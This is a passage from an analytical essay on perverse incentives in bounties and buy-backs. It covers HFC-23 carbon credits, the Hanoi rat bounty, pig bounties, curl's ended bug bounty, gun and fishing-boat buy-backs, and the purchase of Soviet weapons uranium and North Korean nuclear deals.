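Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave factories in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own emissions targets. The rules treated a tonne of the gas HFC-23 as equivalent to more than 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned more than 11,000 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed.

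A factory that produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of HCFC-22 could earn at least 0.03 × 11,000 = 330 credits per tonne of HCFC-22 by burning the HFC-23. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, puts the average price in the early years at around €12 a credit, which would make the 330 credits worth €3,960. Burning the gas cost about €0.17 per credit, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, or €56 in all. In China, a tonne of HCFC-22 sold for 15,000 yuan (roughly €1,500) before a slump in 2008 and 8,000 yuan (roughly €800) afterwards. China taxed the credit revenue at 65 per cent, but the remaining €1,386 was still more than the HCFC-22 sold for after the slump.

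Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest producer, reported about $187 million from credits and $15.5 million from refrigerant sales in the financial year 2012. At such credit prices, a factory could in theory have profited from making HCFC-22 and burning the by-product, even if it threw the HCFC-22 away.

### The caps and how plants responded

The scheme's designers had foreseen the danger and set two limits. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. The waste it claimed per tonne of HCFC-22 could not exceed its lowest annual ratio in that period, and could never exceed 3 per cent. New plants were not eligible. These rules resembled the closed register and early baseline that supporters of payment recommend for coca.

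Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) compared these limits with 163 monitoring reports from the projects. Waste ratios had varied considerably from year to year before the scheme, but once credits were available, most plants kept their ratio at the cap or just above it. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

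Two plants reached their limit early but kept operating for a whole monitoring period in which they could not earn credits. Both produced less HFC-23 waste per tonne of HCFC-22 during that time. The Changshu Haike plant in China had a waste ratio of 1.1 per cent for five months in 2008 and 2009, well below its ratio in any of the years used for its baseline. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also reports that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits, and concludes that the scheme's rules were the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

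Each plant is compared with itself, so differences in equipment between plants can't explain the result. But the comparison covers only two plants, and critics have overstated what it implies. *Ethically Bankrupt* claims that Changshu Haike received about twice as many credits as it would have earned at a ratio of 1.1 per cent. The plant's lowest ratio in the baseline years was 1.64 per cent, so the rules should have limited it to about 50 per cent more credits than it would have earned at 1.1 per cent.

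Not every owner took advantage of the scheme. Two plants produced less HCFC-22 than their limit for several years, although producing more would have earned them more money.

The caps were too high because they were based on each plant's past waste rate, which was higher than it needed to be. The American company DuPont had told the scheme's technical panel in 2004 that one of its plants had a waste rate of 1.374 per cent, but at least half the credited plants had caps about twice that high. A plant that improved its process would lose credits, so it had a reason to keep making waste up to the cap.

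Owners may also have inflated the baseline. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) describes research showing that some plants increased production during the baseline years. They may have been anticipating the credits, but demand for HCFC-22 was growing quickly at the time, so they might have expanded anyway.

The World Bank, which had contracted to buy almost 130 million of the credits, defended the scheme by noting that plants outside it had an average waste ratio of 3.7 per cent. That figure came from atmospheric measurements, and no one had checked it at the factories. Comparisons between plants can also overstate the effect of the credits. Carbon Market Watch (2010) acknowledged that at least five credited plants could also make an older type of refrigerant, and that such plants tended to produce more waste with or without credits.

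### Whether the credits increased the harm

The extra HFC-23 did harm mainly through the credits, each of which let a buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in exchange for the destruction of gas that would otherwise never have existed. The gas itself did little damage because the factories burned it. Any extra HCFC-22 did further harm, since it is also a greenhouse gas and damages the ozone layer.

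*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) compared credits with actual reductions at 12 projects in China and Mexico. Some plants received too many credits, while others received too few because their output had grown past the caps and they burned the extra gas without earning credits. Munnings and colleagues found it likely that the two errors nearly cancelled out. If so, the projects had little effect on net emissions, as intended in an offset scheme.

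HFC-23 is so cheap to destroy that owners joined the scheme even when the rules gave them credit for only part of what they burned. This might not apply to other gases.

Atmospheric measurements also suggest that the payments worked at first. Global emissions of HFC-23 fell from 14,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 tonnes in 2009. But the scheme was very expensive. A 2007 estimate valued the credits expected by 2012 at €4.7 billion, for destruction that would cost about €100 million.

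### Russia without the caps

Russian factories earned similar credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for industrialised countries. They could claim credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. In 2011 three Russian projects removed the safeguards from their documents, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

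Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that all three plants generated more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits for destroying it. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the plants' useful output did not rise to match. At a plant in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2 per cent of the useful SF6 produced, before the plant could earn credits, to 16.9 per cent. At one factory, the ratio of waste HFC-23 to the useful product, HCFC-22, rose from around 1 per cent to more than 4 per cent.

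Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) puts the excess at 66 to 79 per cent of the credits issued for the periods without safeguards. The plants therefore collected roughly two to four extra credits for every genuine one in those periods.

The host country could approve these credits without international supervision, and only 3 per cent of all Joint Implementation credits came from projects that had it. A private auditor, Bureau Veritas, audited the projects but did not question the incentive to make more waste. It also missed that the two HFC-23 projects had reported inconsistent data, which for some periods showed them burning more gas than they generated.

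In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says the researchers cannot prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejects their finding. But it is hard to think of another reason for all three projects to make so much more waste as soon as the limits were gone. The Russian evidence is stronger on this point than the CDM evidence because it covers a clear rule change and a much larger response.

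Even in Russia, the payments probably led to some real reductions. According to *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?*, the factories would probably have released their ordinary waste into the air if nobody had paid them to burn it.

### After the payments ended

In 2011 the CDM lowered its maximum waste ratio from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The European Union, the largest buyer, voted the same year to stop accepting the credits in April 2013, and the price collapsed. Many of the companies then threatened to release their HFC-23, although they had already made large profits and could have kept burning it at little cost. Theorists had debated since the 1960s whether polluters would make such threats to get more money.

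Global emissions rose to a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019. The end of the credits cannot explain all of this rise, because it began after 2009, while the factories were still receiving credits, and many newer plants had never been part of the scheme. Reported cuts in China and India should have brought global emissions down to about 2,400 tonnes by 2018, but air measurements implied 15,900. Some factories must have been releasing gas that did not appear in the official figures.

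Governments have since relied more on legal duties. India ordered its producers to destroy HFC-23 in 2016, an international agreement has required destruction wherever practicable since 2020, and China banned direct releases in 2021. By 2022 emissions had fallen to about 13,900 tonnes, only slightly less than in 2006.

Some public money still goes to the factories, but on different terms. The Quimobásicos plant in Mexico earned an estimated $136 million from credits between 2006 and 2011. In 2021 a fund set up under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, approved $3.8 million to deal with HFC-23 at the same plant. In return, Mexico agreed to keep its emissions below a fixed limit. Under this arrangement, the plant gains nothing by making more waste.

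### The rat bounty in Hanoi

Nobody has documented people in Delhi breeding cobras for a reward, but health inspectors in French Hanoi reportedly found people farming rats for one. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode from colonial records, and he and Clarke reprint some of the documents in a graphic history of the rat hunt.

In 1902, with plague spreading through Asia, the French administration hired men to kill rats in Hanoi. They killed 20,112 on 21 June alone, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. Even this made little difference, so the administration offered the public one cent for each rat tail. IFLScience reports that officials asked for tails because whole corpses were too much trouble to handle.

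Hunters handed in large numbers of tails, but officials then began to notice living rats without tails. Hunters had cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Now I Know's *The Worst Way to Calm the Rat Population?* adds that some people reportedly smuggled rats into the city, and that inspectors discovered breeding operations on the outskirts. The administration soon ended the bounty.

These responses did different amounts of harm. A rat released without its tail would have been in the city anyway, so the administration paid for nothing. Smuggling brought in rats from elsewhere, and a smuggler who kept his animals alive to breed would have made Hanoi's problem worse. The farms were an entry effect, but a farmed rat on the outskirts would have added to the city's plague risk only if it escaped or its owner released it.

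Requiring hunters to hand in whole rats would have stopped them from releasing rats they claimed rewards for, but not from farming them, since a dead farmed rat looks like a dead wild one.

The evidence that people cheated is good by the standards of such stories. French officials had little reason to invent a story that made them look foolish, although they might have exaggerated the dishonesty of the Vietnamese. But the evidence doesn't show how many rats the cheats produced. The tally of tails records only how many the administration paid for, nobody counted the city's living rats, and Saigoneer describes the surviving records as disorganised and incomplete. The bounty probably failed, but it is unknown whether it left Hanoi with more rats.

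### Counting pigs at Fort Benning

The wild pig bounty at Fort Benning is a better test because researchers already had cameras in place to estimate the population. *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017) covers the scheme's first months, up to February 2008. Hunters handed in 1,138 tails in that time. The bounty started at $25 a tail and rose to $40 in January 2008 after hunters complained about the cost of fuel. The Army spent $57,296, including bait and traps, or about $50 a pig.

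Hunters on the post had already been killing an average of 939 pigs a year without a bounty. If they would have killed that many anyway, the bounty added only 199 kills, at about $288 each. The real number may be higher, because the study covered less than a full year, but clearly few of the kills the Army paid for were additional.

The cameras covered two areas of about 36 square kilometres each. In the southern area, density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates are far apart. In the northern area, density rose from 1.58 to 1.95, but the ranges overlap, so the increase could be measurement error. The number of young per adult female roughly tripled in both areas.

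The Army allowed bait only in the south, which suggests that feeding the pigs helped them multiply. Participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste around the post. But the south was also mostly low-lying hardwood forest, while the north was mostly pine, so the southern pigs may simply have had more acorns to eat during the exceptional crop of autumn 2007. Their numbers had also been unusually low when the surveys began, a little over half the 2006 level, so some recovery was likely.

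Hunters' choice of targets also limited the bounty's effect. Adult males made up 45 per cent of the pigs killed in the southern area, perhaps because hunters wanted trophies, but removing males does little to slow population growth. Hunters could also leave an area when pigs became scarce, whereas eradication requires killing the last few. Managers at Fort Benning have since used a different method that targets whole family groups.

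Ditchkoff and colleagues show that the pig population grew during the bounty, at least in the south of the post, but they had no bounty-free area for comparison. They also found no evidence that anyone bred pigs for the money. Hunters would have had to feed and hide a pig until it was worth $40, even though the post already had plenty of wild ones.

A Texas county offered $5 for each pig tail, with the county and the state each contributing $5,000, enough to pay for 2,000 tails. Ditchkoff later said in Texas Standard's *What has four legs, ruins most anything it touches* that bounties could not eradicate pigs. A fixed budget limits how much a sponsor can lose to cheating, but it does not make the remaining pigs easier to find.

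### Rewards for reporting software flaws

Many software developers pay outsiders who report security flaws, so they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. They pay for reports, and since the arrival of AI chatbots, a plausible report takes almost no effort to write.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data over the internet, started such a bounty in April 2019 through the company HackerOne. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced on 26 January 2026 that it would end five days later. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he calls the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project says that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems in bad faith.

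This failure differed from the one in Hanoi because the false reports did not add any flaws to curl. But the maintainers had to read each report closely to find out whether the problem was real, which left them less time for genuine flaws.

AI also helped careful reporters. Tsai writes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, and it now threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time. Ending payment removes the financial motive for sending false reports, but some people may still want the credit for finding a flaw.

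Bounties for software flaws have a better record. In 2013 the computer scientists Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner published a study of three years of bounties for security flaws in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Each programme had cost a little under $600,000. Paid reports accounted for 28 per cent of the flaws that Chrome's developers fixed and disclosed, and 24 per cent of those in Firefox. The researchers judged this good value compared with hiring full-time staff to look for flaws.

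Some people might have reported the same flaws without payment, so the bounties probably contributed less than it appears. The study also predates AI chatbots. The companies behind these browsers could afford more staff to check reports than a small volunteer project can.

A dishonest contributor could in principle do what the rat farmers did, by secretly adding a flaw to a program and having a friend report it. But software projects usually record every change and who made it, so developers can tell when a flaw appeared, whereas French officials had no such record for rats' tails.

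### When making the item pays

Producing a new item for the reward is worthwhile when

qs > c

As with coca, s is the reward, q is the chance of receiving it and c is the cost of the new item. There is no term for harvest income, because nobody else wants to buy a rat's tail or a false report. The condition holds most easily when items are cheap to make and the payer can't tell new ones from those that would have existed anyway.

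Each extra kilogram of HFC-23 below the cap earned at least 11 credits, worth €132 at €12 each, and cost about €2 to burn. Even perfectly accurate measurements could not show which kilograms the plants had made to earn credits. Kilograms above the cap earned no credits, which explains why so many plants stayed close to it.

Carbon Market Watch proposed a maximum waste ratio of 0.2 per cent, far below what any plant had achieved. The factory in the earlier example would then have earned 22 credits per tonne of HCFC-22, worth €264, which is enough to cover the €56 cost of burning all its waste. An extra kilogram of waste would have earned nothing. The 1 per cent limit that the CDM adopted also removed the reason to make more waste per tonne. But at the earlier credit price, the factory could still have earned €1,320 per tonne of HCFC-22, which could have made it worth producing HCFC-22 that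 nobody needed.

False software reports have a low chance of being accepted (q), but they cost so little to produce (c) that submitting them can still be profitable. Suppose a valid report earns 1,000, and someone spends 1 on an AI-written report that has a 1 per cent chance of being accepted. He can expect to receive 10, so he gains 9 on average for each report and has a reason to submit hundreds.

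If the developers required a deposit of 20 with each report and returned it only when the report was valid, someone whose reports are valid 1 time in 100 would lose about 11 per report on average. A careful researcher who spends 300 on a report with a 60 per cent chance of success would still gain 292 on average. But a deposit could also deter honest people who can't spare the money or don't trust the developers to judge their reports fairly.

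## Buying back guns, boats and weapons material

In 1974 the Baltimore police paid $50, no questions asked, for any gun people brought in. They collected about 13,500 guns for roughly $660,000, as Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) recount in their working paper *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* When the police commissioner asked for federal money to continue, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration refused, arguing that the scheme would encourage people to make handguns, or to buy them for less than $50 and sell them to the police.

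An expected buy-back can encourage people to acquire guns or boats even when it pays far less than the purchase price, because owners can use them until the government buys them, unlike rats' tails collected for a bounty.

### A guaranteed resale price

Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, treats the expected buy-back as a resale guarantee. A gun lasts for years, so the cost of owning one for a while is its price minus whatever the owner can sell it for later. In a simplified version, someone who wants a gun for a year buys it when

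v > P − R

Here v is what a year's use is worth to him, P is the price and R is the resale value. Suppose a gun costs 400 new and resells for 100 after a year. A year's ownership then costs 300, so a man who values it at 250 doesn't buy the gun. If he is sure that the city will pay 200 for the gun next year, the cost of ownership falls to 200 and he buys it. If he is unsure, he buys it when he thinks the chance of a buy-back is above 50%.

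The city eventually destroys this gun, but the scheme has put an extra gun in circulation for a year. If the city holds a buy-back every year, the owner can replace the gun each time, and ownership stays higher than it would have been without the scheme. A single buy-back that nobody expected can't have this effect, although sellers may still spend the money on better guns. Mullin also suggested that people may stockpile guns because they take repeated buy-backs as a sign of stricter laws to come.

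*Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003) compares the guaranteed price in a gun buy-back to a price support and to compensation for coca growers. It adds that a buy-back gives thieves a quick and safe way to sell stolen guns, though at a low price.

Even without such expectations, guns from elsewhere can replace those that a city destroys. An economics textbook from Macmillan assumes that sellers will supply Washington, D.C., with as many low-quality used guns as it wants at $84 each. Under that assumption, the city can buy thousands without making guns scarcer or more expensive for residents.

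Manufacturers may also respond to a buy-back by making more guns. *Gun Buybacks and Firm Behavior* (Goering, 2011) models a single gun maker that expects a buy-back. The maker replaces every gun the government destroys if it can commit to a future level of output, and half of them if it can't. In this model, buying 1,000 guns would reduce the stock by 500 at most. The American market has many manufacturers, so the actual fractions could differ.

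### Buy-backs in American cities

The best American evidence is about crime, so it doesn't directly test Mullin's prediction about ownership. Ferrazares and colleagues searched news reports and city records and found 339 buy-backs in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Their crime estimates use only 94 of these buy-backs, in 43 cities with more than 50,000 people, because many police forces did not report to the national database they used.

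Ferrazares and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare monthly gun crime in cities with and without buy-backs, allowing for population, unemployment, policing and gun laws. They found no sign that gun crime had been moving differently in the buy-back cities beforehand. In the version published in 2025, they found no evidence that buy-backs reduce gun crime. With 95 per cent confidence, they ruled out a fall of more than 1.2 per cent in the following year (1.1 per cent in the working paper's abstract). They also found no fall in gun homicides or suicides in national death records.

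The working paper reports that gun crime rose by roughly 7 per cent in the first two months, or at most two extra crimes, while other crime did not change. Ferrazares and colleagues suggest that criminals may have expected fewer victims to be armed. But a test designed for a small number of cities gave a p-value of 0.153, which means a rise this large would occur about 15 times in 100 even if buy-backs had no effect. It is also hard to see how criminals would have noticed a change, because the median buy-back collected only 157 guns.

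The schemes' small size also limits what the null result can prove. The average buy-back collected 14 guns for every 10,000 people in the county. At the national average of 1.2 guns per person, those people would own 12,000, so the city destroyed about one gun in 850. If gun crime fell in proportion, it would fall by 0.12 per cent, a tenth of the smallest reduction the study could rule out. *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States* (Charbonneau, 2023), a review for the research organisation RAND, also warns that worthwhile effects could go undetected because people hand in so few guns.

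Larger buy-backs did no better in the study, and the cities seem to have bought the wrong guns. Surveys of sellers found that most were over 55 and more than half had another gun at home. About a quarter said the guns they sold were not in good working order. In Milwaukee, people handed in older guns with longer barrels and smaller magazines than those used in killings. Cities usually paid between $25 and $450 a gun, when a new or even a used one could easily cost more than $500. Low fixed prices attract the guns that are worth least to their owners, just as uniform payments do with coca fields.

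Boston tried to choose its sellers more carefully in 2006. It paid $200 a gun, put its collection points in high-crime areas, and asked sellers to prove they lived in the city. It received 1,019 guns, all handguns, and shootings fell by 30 per cent over the next four years. The buy-back was part of a wider campaign against violence, so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

### Australia's ban and buy-back

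On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal and state governments had agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and to stop importing them. Anyone who wanted to own another type of gun would need a licence and a genuine reason for having it, and would have to register it.

Owners had to give up the banned guns, but the government paid them roughly what the guns were worth. They handed in 643,726 guns for an average of about A$500 each. If survey estimates of the total are right, the scheme removed about a fifth of the guns in Australia.

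The ban prevented most of the replacement that Mullin feared. A seller could not legally buy another gun of the same type, and few people had time to buy a gun just to hand it in for compensation. Australia has no land borders and made almost no guns for civilians. In a normal year, its gun imports equalled only 1 to 2 per cent of the existing stock.

Queensland's law let people remove "inoperable" guns from the register. Two dealers exploited this by selling guns in that form, and the parts were reassembled in other states, until Queensland changed the law. Compliance ranged from perhaps half of the banned guns in New South Wales and Queensland to 90 per cent in Tasmania. The share of households with a gun did not fall by much, because more than half of gun-owning households had two or more guns.

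Researchers still disagree about how the scheme affected public safety. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (Chapman and colleagues, 2006) found that gun homicides and gun suicides fell at least twice as fast after the laws as before, and that more than a decade passed without a fatal mass shooting. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared states where owners had handed in different numbers of guns. They estimated that the buy-back cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, and found no significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but less precise.

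Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, looked for a sudden break in the trends and found little evidence of one in homicides or suicides, though this kind of test can miss a gradual effect. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, found a significant effect on gun suicides only. Ferrazares and colleagues add that later research found a similar pattern in non-gun deaths, so Leigh and Neill's method may have picked up some other change.

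The case that the buy-back reduced homicide is weak, partly because the banned guns had rarely been used in ordinary crime. Reuter and Mouzos report that homicide was already falling and kept falling at about the same rate, though with five years of data they could not rule out a 10 per cent reduction. The share of gun homicides committed with handguns, which the buy-back did not target, rose from less than a sixth in 1992–93 to half in 2000–01. This suggests that long guns had become harder to get, and some killers may also have switched to handguns.

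The evidence on mass shootings is stronger than critics acknowledge. Australia had six mass killings with guns in roughly eight years up to mid-1997. At that rate, the chance of a decade without one would be well under 1 per cent if such killings occur independently, which is doubtful because one attack can inspire another. In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the research and concluded that the strongest studies are consistent with fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. They also noted that such deaths were already declining before 1996.

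### Australia since the Bondi attack

Australians had replaced the guns long before the next large buy-back. On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. By then the country had a record 4.1 million guns, compared with perhaps 3.2 million before the first buy-back. The population had grown by about half, so there were probably fewer guns per person than there had been then.

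The attackers had obtained their guns legally. Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026) reports that they used shotguns and a straight-pull rifle, a fast-firing design that the 1996 ban did not cover because the user works the bolt by hand. New South Wales has now restricted these rifles. Banning particular models gives manufacturers a reason to design guns that fall just outside the ban.

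New South Wales has also capped gun ownership at four guns each for recreational hunters and ten each for farmers and sport shooters. A cap makes it harder to replace a gun with a different type. Federal law authorised a new national buy-back in January 2026, and the state began its part on 2 November. It will pay up to A$1,000 for most guns and, from 2027, up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings* reports that the state expects people to hand in up to 274,000 guns, and that Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory have declined to join.

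Owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender 8,946 more, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The total is about 4 per cent of the state's maximum, but it is weak evidence of demand because only six police stations were accepting guns.

Owners' expectations could slow the scheme down. According to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*, the cap already applies to anyone buying a new gun, but existing owners don't yet have to surrender theirs. The opposition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters if it wins the next state election. Owners who expect it to win have a reason to wait, as does anyone whose gun might fetch more in 2027. But hardly anyone can profit by buying extra guns now, because the cap already limits new purchases.

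### Fishing boats

Governments buy back fishing boats when a fleet has grown too large for the fish stock. Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila showed in *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (2005) that owners who expect a buy-back will build too many boats. A fishing boat has few other uses, so investors normally risk being stuck with it when catches fall, and an expected buy-back reduces that risk.

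Suppose a catch limit holds the fleet's total profit to 10,000, before the cost of the boats, and each boat costs 100. People will build boats until each earns just enough to cover its cost, which happens at 100 boats. Now suppose they expect the government to buy one boat in five, at 100 each (all sums in today's money). They will build 125, because an average boat then earns 80 from fishing and 20 from the expected purchase. The government spends 2,500 on 25 boats, which leaves a fleet of 100, the same size as without the scheme.

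In this example the catch limit protects the fish, and the only loss is the money. If the limit is weak, the 25 extra boats also deplete the stock while their owners wait for a buyer.

Owners have reason to doubt a government that promises never to buy boats again, because if the fleet grows too large again, another buy-back will look as sensible as the last. In a follow-up paper in 2007, Clark, Munro and Sumaila discussed individual transferable quotas as an alternative. Each owner holds a tradable share of the permitted catch, so building a second boat does not entitle him to more fish. Owners who want to expand must buy shares from others with their own money.

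A fishing fleet can regain capacity after a buy-back even if nobody expected the buy-back. In the 1990s the American government spent about $24 million on 79 boats that caught cod and similar fish off New England. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2000 that 62 previously inactive boats had since begun catching the same fish. The government had not cancelled unused permits, so the owners of these boats could start fishing without building anything, and they restored much of the lost capacity.

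The Bering Sea crab fishery had a better result. Around 2004 the government lent the industry almost $100 million to buy out 25 boats, and the remaining owners repay the loan through a fee on their catch. Quotas followed in 2005, and the number of boats fishing for red king crab fell from about 250 to about 90 in one season, mostly because of the quotas. Many crew members lost their jobs. But crab fishermen had little reason to build boats to sell in the next buy-back, because they would need a share of the catch to use the boats and the industry would have to pay for the buy-back.

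### Uranium from Soviet warheads

The strongest case for buying up a dangerous stockpile is the American purchase of uranium from Soviet nuclear weapons. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in a newspaper article in October 1991. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and its successors had thousands of surplus warheads and little money to guard them. In February 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium over twenty years, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

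Russian plants diluted the uranium from about 90 per cent U-235, the fissile isotope, to the 4 or 5 per cent that power stations use. American utilities bought the fuel, which for years supplied about a tenth of the country's electricity. The Americans paid Russia as it delivered, and Russia had earned about $17 billion by the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013.

American monitors could visit the Russian plants several times a year. They checked that the uranium entering the process was weapons-grade, and instruments on the pipes measured its flow and enrichment as the plants diluted it. Russian monitors could check that the United States used the resulting fuel only for peaceful purposes. The Americans did not watch Russian technicians take warheads apart, so they could not confirm directly which weapons the uranium came from, but they could be much surer that 500 tonnes of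 it was no longer usable in a bomb.

The agreement gave Russia no reason to make more weapons-grade uranium for sale, because the United States paid roughly what the diluted fuel was worth to a power station. On standard assumptions, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 units of enrichment work, and diluting it with natural uranium yields about 24 kilograms of reactor fuel. A plant could make the same fuel directly from the same amount of natural uranium with about 146 units. The Soviet Union had also stopped enriching uranium for weapons by 1988, before anyone proposed a purchase.

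Anyone who made new weapons uranium for the scheme would therefore have done about a third more work than necessary and received the same price. Under the HFC-23 credits, by contrast, making extra waste was profitable.

The deal also ran into trouble because it depended on the commercial market for reactor fuel. When uranium prices fell in the 1990s, the two sides argued over what Russia should receive, and the American government had to spend $325 million on some of the uranium to keep the deal going.

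Some of the reduction might have happened without payment, since Moscow had already promised in 1991 to withdraw and dismantle many of its smaller nuclear weapons. But dismantling a warhead leaves its uranium intact, so thieves could steal it or a later government could put it in a new weapon. Russia had little reason to dilute so much of it without a buyer for the resulting fuel.

The deal left Russia with its enrichment plants, thousands of warheads and, by independent estimates, more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. It also excluded plutonium, the other main material for bombs. A separate agreement in 2000 committed Russia and the United States to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each, but Russia suspended it in 2016. Disposing of plutonium costs money instead of earning it, because plutonium can't be diluted into ordinary fuel as cheaply as uranium can.

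### Being paid to stay short of a bomb

Russia built its weapons for other reasons and later found a buyer for the uranium. A government might instead develop the means to build a bomb partly so that others will pay it to stop. The political scientist Tristan Volpe studies this kind of bargaining in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) and the book *Leveraging Latency* (2023). The problem resembles the extortion objection to paying polluters, except that no higher authority can fine a state that carries on.

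Volpe argues that a state's nuclear programme gives it the most bargaining leverage around the point at which it becomes able to produce the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Other governments won't believe a threat to build a weapon from a state with hardly any nuclear technology, or a promise to stop from one that has almost finished. A sponsor that pays states at this middle stage to stop gives others a reason to reach it.

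In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from a reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the United States considered bombing the site. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that could extract the plutonium, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two power reactors less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first of these was ready.

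International inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. Without the freeze, North Korea's larger reactors might eventually have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The United States spent about $400 million, mostly on the oil. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the work on the new reactors.

The agreement froze the plutonium plants but set up no inspections for enriched uranium, the other route to a bomb. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. The consortium stopped its oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The consortium had fallen years behind on the power reactors, first pouring concrete for them in August 2002, so North Korea could also complain that it had not received what it was promised.

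The collapse was much worse because the fuel rods had stayed at Yongbyon, in sealed containers. After the inspectors left, North Korea extracted plutonium from the rods. The Americans had bought several years of restraint but left North Korea with the means to resume. By contrast, the uranium from the Soviet warheads had already gone to power stations when Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine in 2014.

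North Korea started building the Yongbyon reactor around 1980, long before Washington offered it anything, so the prospect of payment can't have been its original motive. The timing fits Volpe's account of how states use a nuclear programme once they have one, but it is weaker evidence that payments cause states to start one.

### When the stock stays down

A sponsor needs to close off replacements before it starts buying, or at the same time. The size of the payment does not explain which schemes succeeded. Australia paid more for each gun than most American cities did, but it also banned the sale of replacements. New England's boat owners received substantial sums, but the fleet grew back using permits that the government had left in place. Any proposal to buy up AI chips would face the same problem. A sponsor that can't control new supply by law can still set the price below the cost of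 making the item, as the uranium deal did.

Paying the market price works only when holders have little use for the weapons. Russia had far more warheads than it needed, so it was willing to sell their uranium at the price of reactor fuel. A gang member may value a working pistol at several times its shop price, and an offer high enough to persuade him would also let anyone who could buy a pistol in a shop hand it in for a profit.

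Destruction matters most when the seller is likely to change his mind. Anyone who wanted to use the diluted uranium in a bomb would have had to enrich it again, whereas North Korea only had to break the seals on its fuel rods. Even destruction removes only what the contract names. Gun owners in Australia switched to other types of gun, and North Korea had a second route to a bomb. Russia could still build nuclear weapons after the uranium purchase, which succeeded partly because neither government expected it to end that ability.

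## Who is punished, and what rewarded enforcers deliver

The American uranium purchase involved a single seller, and on-site monitors could measure what the money bought. Foreign governments that wanted opium poppy destroyed in Afghanistan had to rely on provincial governors, who chose the fields and reported the results. According to SIGAR's *Counternarcotics* (2018), the United States and Britain reimbursed governors for this *governor-led eradication* at $120 a hectare in 2006, $135 in 2009 and $250 in 2011.

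Eradication was cheaper through governors than through the central force that the American contractor DynCorp set up, which had a budget of $294.6 million over six years and destroyed 9,446 hectares, at about $31,000 per hectare. But a governor had allies and enemies in his province, and no one could tell from the number of hectares he reported whose fields had been destroyed.

### How a governor chose a field

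In the early years, officials in Kabul held a conference for the governors before each planting season, where they handed out maps of target areas, announced how much eradication they expected, and negotiated over tractors. A planning cell that Britain had set up in the counternarcotics ministry drew the maps to target farmers with good access to roads and markets, who could most easily earn a living from something else.

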